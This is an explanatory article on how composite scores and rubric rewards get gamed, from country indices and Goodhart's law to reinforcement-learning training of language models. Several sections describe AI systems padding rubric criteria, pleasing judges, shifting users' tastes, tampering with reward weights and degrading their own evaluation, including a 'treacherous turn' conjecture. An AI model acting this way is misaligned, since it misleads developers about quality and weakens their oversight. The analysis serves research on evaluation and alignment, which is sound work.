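# Gaming of composite scores by AI systems that influence their own indicators

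## What a composite score is and how a scored system can affect it

A composite score combines several measured quantities, or indicators, into one number. International organisations publish such scores to rank countries on competitiveness, innovation or environmental sustainability, and AI developers use them to grade and train language models. Each indicator has a weight, which sets how much it counts, and an aggregation rule, most often a weighted sum, produces the final score. Gaming a composite score means raising it without a matching rise in the quality it stands for. Schools, hospitals and ministries have done this with the scores used to govern them. An AI system may have additional ways to do it, because it writes the text that a grader reads, talks to the people who rate it, and sometimes runs on the same computers as the scoring program.

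*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on training language models with weighted checklists, contains a typical case. A user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident asks what the cause could be. The checklist, or rubric, for this question has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total, and a judge (here a second language model) decides whether an answer meets each one. Listing concrete warning signs earns 10 points, avoiding a single certain diagnosis 9, stating that the pain followed a car accident 8, and describing whiplash or neck strain 7. The most important advice for this user is to get urgent care in person, and the criteria that deal with the emergency are worth 59 points in total. An answer that failed all of those criteria and met the rest would still score 174 points, about three quarters of the total.

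### Building a composite

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's research centre, is the fullest manual on building composite scores, such as those used to rank countries. It sets out ten steps, starting with a theoretical framework that defines what to measure and ending with charts that present the result. The steps in between include filling in missing data and testing how far the rankings move when one choice changes. Calculating the score consists of choosing the indicators, putting them on one scale, weighting them and aggregating them.

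The handbook's running example is the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, whose eight indicators include patents per head, technology exports and mean years of schooling. These are in different units, so the builder has to normalise the data before combining them. One common method, min-max, subtracts the lowest value in the group and divides by the range. Schooling in the 23 example countries runs from 7.1 years to 12, so Finland, with 10, gets (10 − 7.1)/(12 − 7.1) = 0.59. Another method, the z-score, counts standard deviations from the average and gives Finland 0.26. The choice of method affects the composite even before the builder sets any weights, because z-scores give extreme values more influence, while min-max can exaggerate small differences between countries.

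AI evaluations use the same operations. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports written by AI agents, has 101 rubric items, each scored from 1 to 10. Of these, 66 measure what a report covers and 35 measure the quality of the covered material. The benchmark computes coverage and quality separately, merges them for each criterion, and then combines the criteria into broader dimensions. A plain sum of all 101 items would have given coverage almost twice the weight of quality, even if no one had chosen that weighting.

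Once the indicators share a scale, the weighted sum is

S = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ... + wk·xk

where each x is an indicator and each w its weight. In country indices the weights usually lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. In a rubric each x is typically 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, some weights may be negative to penalise things an answer should avoid, and the program divides the sum by the total of the positive weights.

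This rule allows compensation, which means that a high value on one indicator makes up for a low value on another. If indicator i falls by some amount d, a rise of d·wi/wj in indicator j restores the score exactly, however bad the state of i has become. The OECD handbook points out that people who set weights usually mean them as measures of importance, but in a sum they work as rates of exchange. If the warning signs have a weight of 10, any 10 points gained elsewhere can replace them.

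Other aggregation rules allow less compensation between indicators. The handbook compares two imaginary countries, one with values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four equally weighted indicators and the other with 6 on all four. Their sums are equal, but a geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes the fourth root, gives the lopsided country 2.14 and the balanced one 6. Raising one of the lopsided country's low values from 1 to 2 increases its geometric mean by 19%, while a one-point improvement on one indicator increases the balanced country's by only 4%. A rule that takes the minimum of the four values allows no compensation at all.

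### How procedures set the weights

Most country composites weight their indicators equally, and some builders ask experts to divide 100 points among them. Because the builder chooses among many methods, the builder is the first person able to tilt the result, and the OECD's *Composite Indicators of Country Performance* warned that composites can be "misleading and easily manipulated". Letting an optimisation procedure set the weights seems to address this. These procedures differ in what they optimise.

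A builder who knows how past cases turned out can choose the weights with which the composite would have best predicted those outcomes. Two methods in the handbook come close to this. Conjoint analysis asks people to choose between scenarios and infers the weights that would explain their choices. The unobserved components model treats the indicators as noisy readings of one hidden quantity and gives the noisier ones less weight. Fitted weights are appealing because they rest on evidence, but that evidence dates from a time when nobody was trying to move the indicators to change the score.

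Weights can also be based on how the indicators vary and move together across the scored units. Principal components analysis and factor analysis find a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the variation, and derive the weights from how strongly each indicator is related to them. The handbook states that these weights correct for overlap between indicators and do not measure importance. In its technology example, technology exports get a weight of 0.06 from factor analysis and 0.21 from a procedure in which people compare the indicators in pairs.

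The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each country its own set of non-negative weights, chosen to make its score as high as possible, on condition that no country would score above 1 with the same weights. In the handbook's example, Finland, the United States and Sweden all reach 1, each with different weights. The method is politically attractive because no government can complain of unfair treatment when no other weights would have given it a higher score.

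An AI training program can also recompute a composite's weights from the scored model's own behaviour during training, for instance by moving weight toward criteria that the model's recent answers still fail. This differs from the country methods more in degree than in kind. One country among 23 has a slight effect on variance-based weights and, under benefit of the doubt, a good deal of effect on its own weights. A single model in training supplies all the data from which the program computes the next weights.

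### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People worried about what happens to a measure under pressure long before machine learning. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the stock of money to control inflation. That stock can be defined in several ways, and each country tended to pick the definition that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Britain had changed its approach to monetary management in 1971, and Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, called the experience since then "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a 1975 paper reprinted as Goodhart (1984). He drew the general lesson that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

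*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates the point with wedding rings. Suppose that ring sales in April predict weddings in June, and that weddings predict births a year or so later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because people can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The correlation was real, but it depended on people's habits at a time when nobody was using it to control births.

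*Goodhart's law* (2018), an online repost of what reads as Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. According to the entry, the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that the central banks had chosen as targets, which were the ones with the best record. This bears on optimised weights because a good past fit had not protected those measures, although the entry acknowledges that the oil shock and property boom of those years make the evidence less clear.

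The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known wording of Goodhart's law in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is much broader than the original, which was about statistical relationships in monetary policy and did not involve cheating.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, stated a companion law in the same decade. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes it: the more weight a quantitative indicator has in social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The law therefore covers both the indicator and the activity it measures. Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves, can illustrate both problems. Officers can put off recording a complaint until they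 have solved the case, which falsifies the number. They can also arrange a lighter sentence for a burglar who confesses to a string of old burglaries, which raises the number but makes the police work worse.

### How training makes the score a target

Reinforcement learning, the method by which developers train models on such scores, turns a measure into a target by construction. The model in training, called the policy because it is a rule for choosing outputs, writes several answers to the same question. The judge scores each one, and the training program adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeats this cycle 300 times, with 64 questions in each round and eight answers to each question. The adjustment uses only the score. With weights that add up to 1, the average score under a weighted sum is w1·p1 + ... + wk·pk, where p is the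 chance that the policy meets a given criterion. Meeting a criterion more often therefore raises the average score in proportion to its weight, whether the criterion is hard or trivial. In the paper's example, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care adds as much to the score as a reminder to stay hydrated, though the decision takes clinical reasoning and the reminder takes almost no effort. Training can favour the reminder even if the model has no intention to cheat. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, extend the point to deep learning in general, where training means improving a chosen measure. The score used in training is the proxy score. To find out whether quality rose along with it, researchers need a reference score, a stronger measure that they keep out of training.

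### Four routes to a higher score

A little notation helps distinguish the ways a scored system can raise its score without being better. Each indicator's reading x equals t + e, where t is the true level of what the indicator should capture and e is the error in the reading. The score is the sum of w·(t + e) over all indicators, where w is the indicator's weight. A system can raise its score by changing t, e or w.

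Moving effort toward what is scored changes t. This requires no power over the measurement, and the readings stay accurate, but the system does more of what counts, or of what counts and takes little effort, and less of everything else. Thomas and Uminsky recount that when English hospitals faced targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room. Emergency patients may well have waited less, but patients outside the target were worse off. A model that talks about whiplash and omits the emergency makes the same kind of shift, provided it really meets the criteria it gets credit for.

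The same targets led hospitals to keep patients queuing in ambulances and to count stretchers in hallways as beds. Both practices changed the measurement, so they fall under self-influence, which is the power of a scored system to change how its indicators are measured, who or what supplies them, or how they are weighted. The remaining three routes are all forms of self-influence.

A system can shape its outputs to please the judge. Essay-grading software that relies on sentence length, vocabulary and spelling gives good marks to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. The software hasn't changed, but the error in the score, e, has gone up because the text gets credit for a quality it lacks. This differs from other effort directed at a fixed judge because the system's own output now determines how accurate the score is. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*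 (2026) draws its formal line in the same place, between a "Goodhart regime", where a system games a fixed evaluation, and a "Campbell regime", where its outputs degrade the evaluation. The line can be hard to see in practice, since clear and confident prose is sometimes a real merit and sometimes hides the lack of an answer.

Changing the people or surroundings that supply the data is slower. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses the term feedback tampering for the case in which a system influences the users whose responses train its reward model, a second model that learns to predict human approval. A recommender system scored on user satisfaction could raise its score by finding better material, or by shifting its users' tastes toward material that is easy to supply. In the second case the ratings are honest, but whether e has grown depends on whether to count the users' current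 opinions or the opinions they would have held without the system, and refining the questionnaire cannot settle that.

The crudest way for a system to raise its score is to interfere directly with the measurement or the weights. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters grades, which changes the metric without affecting learning. For reinforcement learning, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. In the paper's toy example, an agent earns reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area and loses it for pushing rocks, but one floor tile lets the agent change the parameters of the reward. In a composite, the weights are such parameters. A system that could edit them could raise its score without changing any indicator, by shifting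 weight to the indicators on which it already does well. Editing the weights usually requires access that a scored system should not have, but if a procedure updates them based on the system's behaviour, the system's ordinary outputs already change them.

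## Theory of gaming under fixed measurement

Economists mathematically modelled how effort shifts toward scored tasks long before language models were trained on rubrics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who gives a worker several tasks but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is the American dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills that standardised exams test.

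### Effort moves to the measured task

In the model, the worker divides effort among the tasks and bears a personal cost that depends on the whole division. The employer pays a base wage plus a fixed rate per measured point, and the worker adds effort to each task until the last bit costs as much as it earns. Suppose that exams capture basic skills without noise and miss higher-order skills entirely. The best rate of pay per point of basic skills is then

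rate = B1 − k·B2

where B1 and B2 are the values to the school of a little more teaching of basic and of higher-order skills, and k is the amount of higher-order teaching that one more unit of basic teaching displaces. If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and k is 0.5, the school should pay 0.5 per point, half of what it would pay if the tasks did not compete. If k is above 1, it would do better to penalise good exam results. If teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, k is negative and the best rate rises above 1. Noise in the exam shrinks the rate further when teachers dislike risky pay.

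A more extreme result of theirs concerns a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. Punctuality and these unmeasured qualities compete for the contractor's attention. The contractor enjoys working up to a point, so a flat fee still buys some effort, which the contractor is willing to divide as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all their attention into it, so the best contract has no bonus, however accurately the homeowner can measure the finishing date. This result depends on the two activities being perfect substitutes. In the teacher's case, the activities compete less strongly, so the best contract can include some reward. Reinforcement learning has no obvious equivalent of the flat fee, because a program learns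 nothing from a round of training in which every answer gets the same score.

The model concerns effort, and its exam results are accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention falsified measurement only in passing. One of their examples is a South Carolina teacher who gave students the answers to a state test in 1989. They add in a footnote that the cost of manipulation can be chosen so that the best incentives are exactly the same as with random measurement error. An employer might therefore weaken the incentives by the same amount in both cases, even though the exam results would be falsified in only one of them.

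### The same argument for AI training

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, by Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang, applies this theory to the relationship between a developer and a model. Its first result mainly assumes that output quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the model responds to the evaluation, and that the model's effort is limited. The proofs also assume that the developer values every dimension and that effort on one dimension improves only that dimension, with diminishing returns.

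The model behaves as if it maximised a blend of the score and the developer's real aims. The share that belongs to the score is λ, a number between 0 and 1, which a developer could estimate by comparing the model's behaviour with and without evaluation. For each dimension, the paper defines a distortion index

D = λr/w + (1 − λ)

Here r is the dimension's weight in the score and w, in this formula only, is the value the developer actually places on it. If λ is 0.5, a dimension with twice the weight it deserves has a D of 1.5. A dimension missing from the score has r = 0, so its D is 1 − λ, which is 0.5 in this example. Every scored dimension has a higher D than that.

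Under the paper's Proposition 1, every unscored dimension gets less effort than it would under the best division of the budget, which leaves the developer worse off. The proof is by contradiction. At the model's optimum, a little more effort brings the same return on every dimension. If an unscored dimension, with its low D, received as much effort as in the best division, the scored dimensions would need more effort than in that division to keep returns equal, and the total would exceed the budget.

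The proposition gives the direction of the loss but not its size. Wang and Huang call reward hacking inevitable in the sense that the loss is never exactly zero, but the loss may be trivial if the score leaves out only trivial things. They also accept that the loss shrinks when effort on scored dimensions benefits unscored ones, as careful reasoning might improve both accuracy and coherence.

The paper proposes that developers use D as a forecast, since r can come from the gradients of a reward model and w from expert judgement. For example, if raters cannot tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing mistake, user satisfaction has too much weight compared with accuracy, and a high D for satisfaction predicts flattery. But D is a less reliable guide than the paper suggests, because using D to rank dimensions by effort works only if the developer values them equally. If λ is 0.5, an unscored dimension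 worth 10 has a D of 0.5 and an effective weight of 5, while a dimension worth 1 with a score weight of 3 has a D of 2 and an effective weight of 2. With equal returns to effort, the unscored dimension gets more effort despite its lower D.

A D above 1 also doesn't necessarily mean too much effort, because the dimensions compete for one budget. For example, three dimensions might each be worth 1 and have score weights of 2, 10 and 0, with quality growing with the square root of effort. The first has a D of 1.5, but it receives about 7% of the effort, while the best division would give it a third. A developer therefore has to compare each D with the others. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) includes an index inspired by this one, but computes it from how many test questions cover each dimension. High values in that version mean neglect, and it cannot detect a dimension with too much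 weight.

In Proposition 2, each tool a model uses adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, ten tools create at least 55 dimensions and a hundred tools create at least 5,050. A team that checks five dimensions per tool would cover 50 of the 55 with ten tools, but only 500 of the 5,050 with a hundred. As the number of tools grows, coverage falls toward zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of that number.

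That result follows arithmetically from the assumption about pairs. The paper also claims that distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a given share of unscored dimensions. This requires distortion to rise steadily with the unscored share, which Proposition 1 does not establish. A thousand unscored interactions that hardly matter could harm the developer less than one that matters.

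One objection is that a single judge could read the whole transcript and take every interaction into account. Wang and Huang reply that a judge who returns one number covers one dimension. This reply is hard to reconcile with their own formal model, in which the scored dimensions affect the AI's behaviour through a weighted sum, which is also one number. Effort depends on which dimensions move that number and by how much, so a judge who noticed every interaction would have better coverage than the reply allows. The paper's conjectures about AI systems that degrade their own evaluation are separate, because both propositions hold the evaluation fixed.

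### A worked example with two indicators

Neither paper deals with a builder who refits the weights, but the following example does, using invented numbers. A score has two indicators, with weights w1 and w2. The scored party can pad either indicator, which means raising its reading without improving the quality behind it. Each point of score adds 1 to the party's payoff, and padding indicator i by g subtracts ci·g²/2, where c1 = 10 and c2 = 1.

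Padding indicator i a little more adds wi to the score and costs ci·g, so the party stops at g = wi/ci. The padding then raises the score by wi·g, and the total inflation is

w1²/c1 + w2²/c2

The weight enters twice because it determines both how much padding is worthwhile and how much each unit of padding adds to the score.

Equal weights give inflation of 0.025 + 0.25 = 0.275. Suppose the second indicator predicted quality well in old data, when nobody had a reason to pad it, and the builder refits the weights to 0.2 and 0.8. Inflation rises to 0.004 + 0.64 = 0.644. If everyone faces the same costs, every score goes up by 0.644 and the ranking does not change. If a rival's costs are three times as high, the rival gets a third of the inflation, and the party with the lower costs gains an unearned lead.

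| Weights | Inflation, low-cost party | Inflation, rival | Unearned lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.092 | 0.183 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.644 | 0.215 | 0.429 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.035 | 0.069 |
| 0.91 / 0.09 | 0.091 | 0.030 | 0.061 |

The third row shows the weights a refit would have produced if the indicator that is harder to pad had been the better predictor, and these weights reduce gaming. So refitting makes a score easier to game only to the extent that the indicators with the best record are also easier to pad. The weights in the last row minimise inflation and are proportional to the padding costs. They ignore how well each indicator measures quality, so a builder who used them could get a score that is hard to game but measures quality too poorly to be useful.

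*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) uses the same kind of cost in a general model of scores such as credit ratings, where a consumer can spread spending over several cards to look less indebted. If everyone is equally able to distort an indicator, the person reading it can subtract the expected distortion and recover the true value. But when abilities differ, that person cannot tell whether a high reading comes from real quality or from skill at distortion.

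The squares in the example come from the assumption that each further unit of padding costs more than the last. If the cost per unit is constant, a party either does no gaming or does as much as it can. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) gives the condition under which a weighted sum makes gaming unprofitable. For a score resting on one signal, every gaming action must cost at least as much as its effect on that signal. If padding an indicator costs 0.6 per unit, it loses money at a weight of 0.5 and is profitable without limit at a weight of 0.8. A small refit of the weights could then have no effect on gaming or a very large one. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) shows a related result: with constant costs and a pass mark to reach, a party can do all its gaming on the one indicator where a point of score costs least.

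### Competitors whose efforts cancel

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) models competition between equally able parties under such a score, using recommender systems that rank content by a weighted sum of predicted user behaviours such as clicks and likes. Two producers compete for the top place in one user's feed, and one producer's item is worth more to the user. The prediction for each behaviour is the sum of the item's value, a bias specific to that behaviour, random error, and whatever the producer has added by manipulation, such as through a misleading headline.

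Each behaviour then has three properties. Value-faithfulness (VF) is the expected difference in that behaviour between the better and the worse item when nobody manipulates. A like usually has a higher VF than a click, because people also click on things they turn out not to value. Noise is the variance of the prediction error, which is higher for behaviours with little past data. Strategy-robustness (A) is how hard the behaviour is to manipulate, with quadratic costs as in the worked example.

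Without manipulation, the best weight for the user is proportional to value-faithfulness divided by noise variance. Suppose likes have a value-faithfulness of 2 and a variance of 4, while clicks have 1 for both. The ratios are 0.5 and 1, so clicks should get two thirds of the weight even though they are the less faithful signal. This example supports optimising the weights, and Milli and colleagues also test the formula on Facebook data.

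When producers do manipulate, each of them puts the same effort into behaviour j:

effort = f·wj/Aj

Each producer's effort is the weight divided by the cost, as before, multiplied by a factor f for how likely a small gain in score is to change the ranking. The two efforts are equal because both producers face the same costs and one producer's gain in the chance of ranking first is the other's loss. Equal efforts add the same amount to both scores, so the better item comes first exactly as often as it would have without manipulation. The best weights for the user therefore stay the same, and strategy-robustness has no effect on them.

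Each producer still has to make the effort to keep up with the other, but neither improves its chance of ranking first. In the worked example, where padding uses resources equal to half the inflation, the refit would raise the resources each producer wastes from 0.14 to 0.32 without changing the ranking. Weights chosen for the producers' benefit therefore favour behaviours that are hard to fake. Noise has a less regular effect on the producers. With very high noise the ranking is close to a lottery, and with very low noise a small gain in score rarely changes the order, so manipulation is not worthwhile in either case.

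The favorable result for the user depends heavily on equal costs. With unequal costs, the producer who can manipulate at lower cost gains a lead, as in the table, and the best weights for the user would have to account for that. Milli and colleagues note another limit: if the producers' efforts improved the content, they would no longer be neutral for the user.

### Refitting weights to gamed data

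A builder who notices the gaming can collect new data and refit the weights. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) studies the effects of refitting. In the model, a designer, such as a search engine, sees one number for each agent, such as a website, and assigns the agent a value that should match its true quality. The designer calculates this value by multiplying the number by a coefficient β, which acts as a weight, and adding a constant. Each agent inflates its number in proportion to β and to its own gaming ability.

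In their numerical example, true quality and gaming ability both have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. Before anyone pads, the number equals true quality, so a regression gives a β of 1. Once the designer uses that coefficient, agents pad, and half of the variation in the new data reflects gaming ability. A regression on data gathered under β gives a new coefficient of 1/(1 + β²), so the first refit lowers β from 1 to 0.5. Agents then pad less, so the next refit gives 0.8, and the two after that give 0.61 and 0.73. The sequence settles at about 0.68, a fixed point where refitting gives the same coefficient again.

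The fixed point is not the best the designer can do. The average squared error in the example, once the constant has removed the average padding, is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first part of the error comes from responding too little to real differences, and the second from responding to padding. The original coefficient of 1 gives an error of 1, the same as ignoring the data and assigning everyone the average. The error is about 0.32 at the fixed point and reaches its minimum, about 0.29, at a β of 0.59. To explain why the fixed point doesn't minimize the error, Frankel and Kartik split the error differently, into the error that remains even with the best use of the padded data and the additional error from using those data less well. The coefficient at the fixed point already makes the best use of the data, so lowering β slightly adds almost none of this additional error, while the reduced padding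 makes the data more informative.

To get this benefit, the designer has to commit to a rule that looks wrong. At 0.59, the agents pad less, and a regression on the resulting data gives 0.74. A designer who switched to 0.74 would bring the padding back. In a market with many banks, a bank that used credit data less than its competitors would lose out, so Frankel and Kartik expect competition to produce the fixed point. In their example, refitting alone removes most of the naive rule's error, and commitment removes only 9% of the error that remains at the fixed point. Commitment can help much more if the agents with the lowest true quality are the best at gaming.

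Flatter here means that the designer's decision responds less to the score. It does not imply that the weights should be equal. With several indicators, Ball finds that the most accurate score gives some of them less weight than the equilibrium without a score would, to discourage distortion, and others more, to keep the score right on average. The cut is larger for indicators that people differ more in their ability to distort. It is also larger for indicators that are more informative about quality, because these attract high weights and therefore distortion. Setting weights this way is also optimisation, but unlike the refit in the worked example, it takes the response to the weights into account. This requires knowing how gaming ability varies, which the designer cannot learn from outcomes that predate the gaming.

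These results reverse if the designer values what the agents do in response. Skill at preparing for a test may predict success at university, which would make gaming ability part of what the university wants to find. In the numerical example, the designer should respond more strongly than at the fixed point once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of the quality of interest. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Qiaochu Wang, Yan Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes another way for an employer to benefit. If the employer publishes its hiring formula, weak candidates copy a feature that is easy to acquire and was only correlated with talent. Strong candidates can no longer rely on that feature, so they invest in one that makes them more productive.

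Gans and Kominers (2026) prove in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* that replacing a gameable indicator with a cleaner one can increase gaming. When scores determine prices, such as wages or credit terms, partly cleaning a metric increases trust in it. If gaming still accounts for most of the metric's variation, trust grows faster than the opportunity to game shrinks, so gaming increases. When scores determine only rank, with a fixed number of places, cleaning the metric always reduces average gaming.

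### How the error is distributed

The models so far describe the scored party's costs and incentives. Another line of theory omits these and studies what happens to the goal as selection on a proxy score, by any selector, becomes more severe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy score as the goal plus an independent error and look at the options with the highest proxy scores. The result depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

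When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top options falls to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. When the goal is confined between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, stricter selection improves the goal up to a point and then has no further effect. If the error follows a power law, so that very large values are uncommon but far from negligible, and its tail is thicker than the goal's, the correlation among the top options becomes negative. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective one can be. With an overall correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1%, for example by keeping the best of a hundred answers, would need a correlation of 0.99995.

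The optimiser's strength also matters in a different model. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy with a modest amount of information still improves on present performance.

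Assuming that the goal and the error are independent is convenient but often doubtful, because undeserved credit can raise a bad answer's score more than a good one's. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption and distinguishes three outcomes by what happens to the goal. In the benign case, the proxy loses its correlation with the goal among the top options, but the goal still rises toward its maximum. In the weak case, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum. In the strong case, the goal falls to its minimum.

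They solve two cases. If the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome is benign whether or not they are correlated. A negative correlation even helps, because an option then needs a higher true value to reach the same proxy score. In the other case, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. Selecting for high proxy scores then mostly selects for large errors, so the goal falls to its minimum.

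In the second case, the expected goal falls surprisingly fast. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the earlier work as suggesting that the outcome depends mainly on the relative thickness of the tails, but cautions that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, a thinner tail makes the expected goal fall faster. Doubling the required proxy score cuts the expected goal to a quarter with one tail and to an eighth with the next thinner one. A thinner tail means that an error of a given size points more strongly to a bad option. This is a single constructed example, but it refutes the idea that thinner tails are always safer.

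Majka and El-Mhamdi leave composite scores to future work and hope that combining several proxies for the same goal will reduce the error. A weighted sum averages out independent errors but not an error that all the indicators share, such as a judge's preference for confident prose. If one indicator has a much heavier tail than the rest, its errors will also dominate the extreme scores, even at a low weight.

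Each reading in a rubric lies between 0 and 1, so the error is bounded and the limits in these proofs cannot be reached. The relation between error and goal still matters, because if the answers that receive the most undeserved credit also leave out the difficult criteria, choosing the highest-scoring answers can mean choosing worse ones, even without a heavy tail.

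## Theory of gaming when the system can alter its indicators

A builder who refits the weights or adds an indicator relies on readings that the scored party cannot degrade. The two propositions in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* also rely on this, since both belong to the paper's Goodhart regime, where the evaluation stays fixed. In the Campbell regime, the agent uses part of its resources to reduce the number of dimensions that the evaluation can assess accurately. It does this by producing outputs that are harder to check, without changing the evaluator's code.

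A developer can improve the outcome in the Goodhart regime by scoring more dimensions, but in the Campbell regime a capable agent may reduce coverage faster than the developer can extend it.

### Two conjectures about capability

Wang and Huang begin with the mild assumption that coverage never rises as the agent becomes more capable. More capable agents produce longer chains of tool use and more intricate reasoning, and an evaluation signal of fixed size captures less of a more complex output, even if the agent isn't acting strategically. The assumption is open to doubt, because a more capable agent can also explain itself more clearly, and developers can use the same progress to build better evaluators. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a human cause of lower coverage. It cites work by Athey and colleagues showing that when an AI frequently makes the decisions, workers have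 less reason to gather their own information and "fall asleep at the wheel".

The conjectures need a stronger assumption. The agent has a budget B, which represents its capability, and diverts an amount m of it to degrading the evaluation. This reduces coverage from K0 to K0 − h(m), where h describes how effective the degradation is, and leaves B − m for producing quality.

The first conjecture is that there is a threshold, B*, below which the agent puts its whole budget into quality and above which m is positive. When the budget is small, an extra unit spent on quality brings a very large return, larger than any finite gain from manipulation. As the budget grows, the marginal return to quality diminishes, while the marginal gain from manipulation grows with some power of B. The two must therefore cross, and B* is the budget at which they do.

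The second conjecture is a capability trap. Below the threshold, the developer benefits from every increase in capability. Just above it, if the switch is sharp enough, the loss from worse evaluation and diverted effort may exceed the gain from a larger budget, so a more capable agent would give worse results. Wang and Huang present this as an economic mechanism for the "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that an AI system might cooperate while it is weak and defect once it is strong. Only the agent's budget changes across the threshold, while its objective stays the same.

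Wang and Huang call both conjectures unproved. They regard the assumptions as plausible but less secure than the axioms behind their propositions. The crossing argument shows only that the returns cross at least once. A single threshold would require the net gain from manipulation to rise steadily with B, which depends on functions that the paper does not specify. Wang and Huang give no calculation for the trap and observe only that the loss could outweigh the gain. Testing either conjecture would require sufficiently capable systems.

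The paper's formal model also omits the case in which an agent would gain from reducing the evaluation's coverage. In the model, a dimension that drops out of the evaluation stops earning the agent any reward, so reducing coverage lowers the agent's total reward. The agent would gain only if the judge kept giving credit for what it could no longer check. This is realistic, since a judge that cannot follow a long argument may well give it full marks.

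### A worked threshold

The following invented example does include such credit. A system spends m on influencing an indicator and the rest of its budget on quality, and its score is

w1·√(B − m) + w2·0.1·m

True quality is √(B − m), where B is the budget and m is the part used for influence, so the returns to honest effort diminish. Each unit of influence adds 0.1 to the second indicator. The formula leaves out the honest part of that indicator, which does not affect the choice of m. Once quality reaches 5·w1/w2, another unit of influence adds more to the score than another unit of honest effort. With equal weights, this happens at a quality of 5, which takes a budget of 25. At B = 100, the system puts 25 into quality and 75 into influence. True quality is then 5, though the same budget could have produced 10.

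| Weights | Threshold budget | Influence at B = 100 | Quality at B = 100 | Score at B = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 400 | 0 | 10 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 25 | 75 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 1.6 | 98.4 | 1.25 | 8.1 |

Shifting weight to the indicator that the system can influence makes the threshold come sooner. The effect is steep because the threshold depends on the square of the ratio between the weights. The top and bottom rows have almost the same score, but their quality differs by a factor of eight.

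A builder cannot foresee this from old data. Suppose the builder starts with equal weights and studies systems with budgets below 25. None of them spends anything on influencing the second indicator, so the data contain no sign of gaming. If that indicator predicts quality well, a refit may raise its weight to 0.8. Under the new weights, every system with a budget above 1.6 starts to influence the indicator.

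In this example, quality stops rising at the threshold but never falls, however large the budget, so the first conjecture holds and the second does not. A trap requires an added condition, such as a fixed amount of budget that the system must use before it can influence the judge. If it needs 9 units to learn how the judge works, then with equal weights it uses no influence up to B = 64, where quality is 8. Above that budget it starts to influence the judge, and quality drops to 5. A trap also appears if influence becomes more effective with capability. If each unit of influence adds 0.004·B instead of 0.1, the threshold is still 25, but quality then declines as the budget grows, to 1.25 at B = 100.

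### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Researchers had already studied predictive systems that influence the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant it considers likely to default, which makes default more likely. The paper writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and judges the model by its average error on those data. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average error on the data produced by deploying the original model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average error on the data that deploying that other model would produce.

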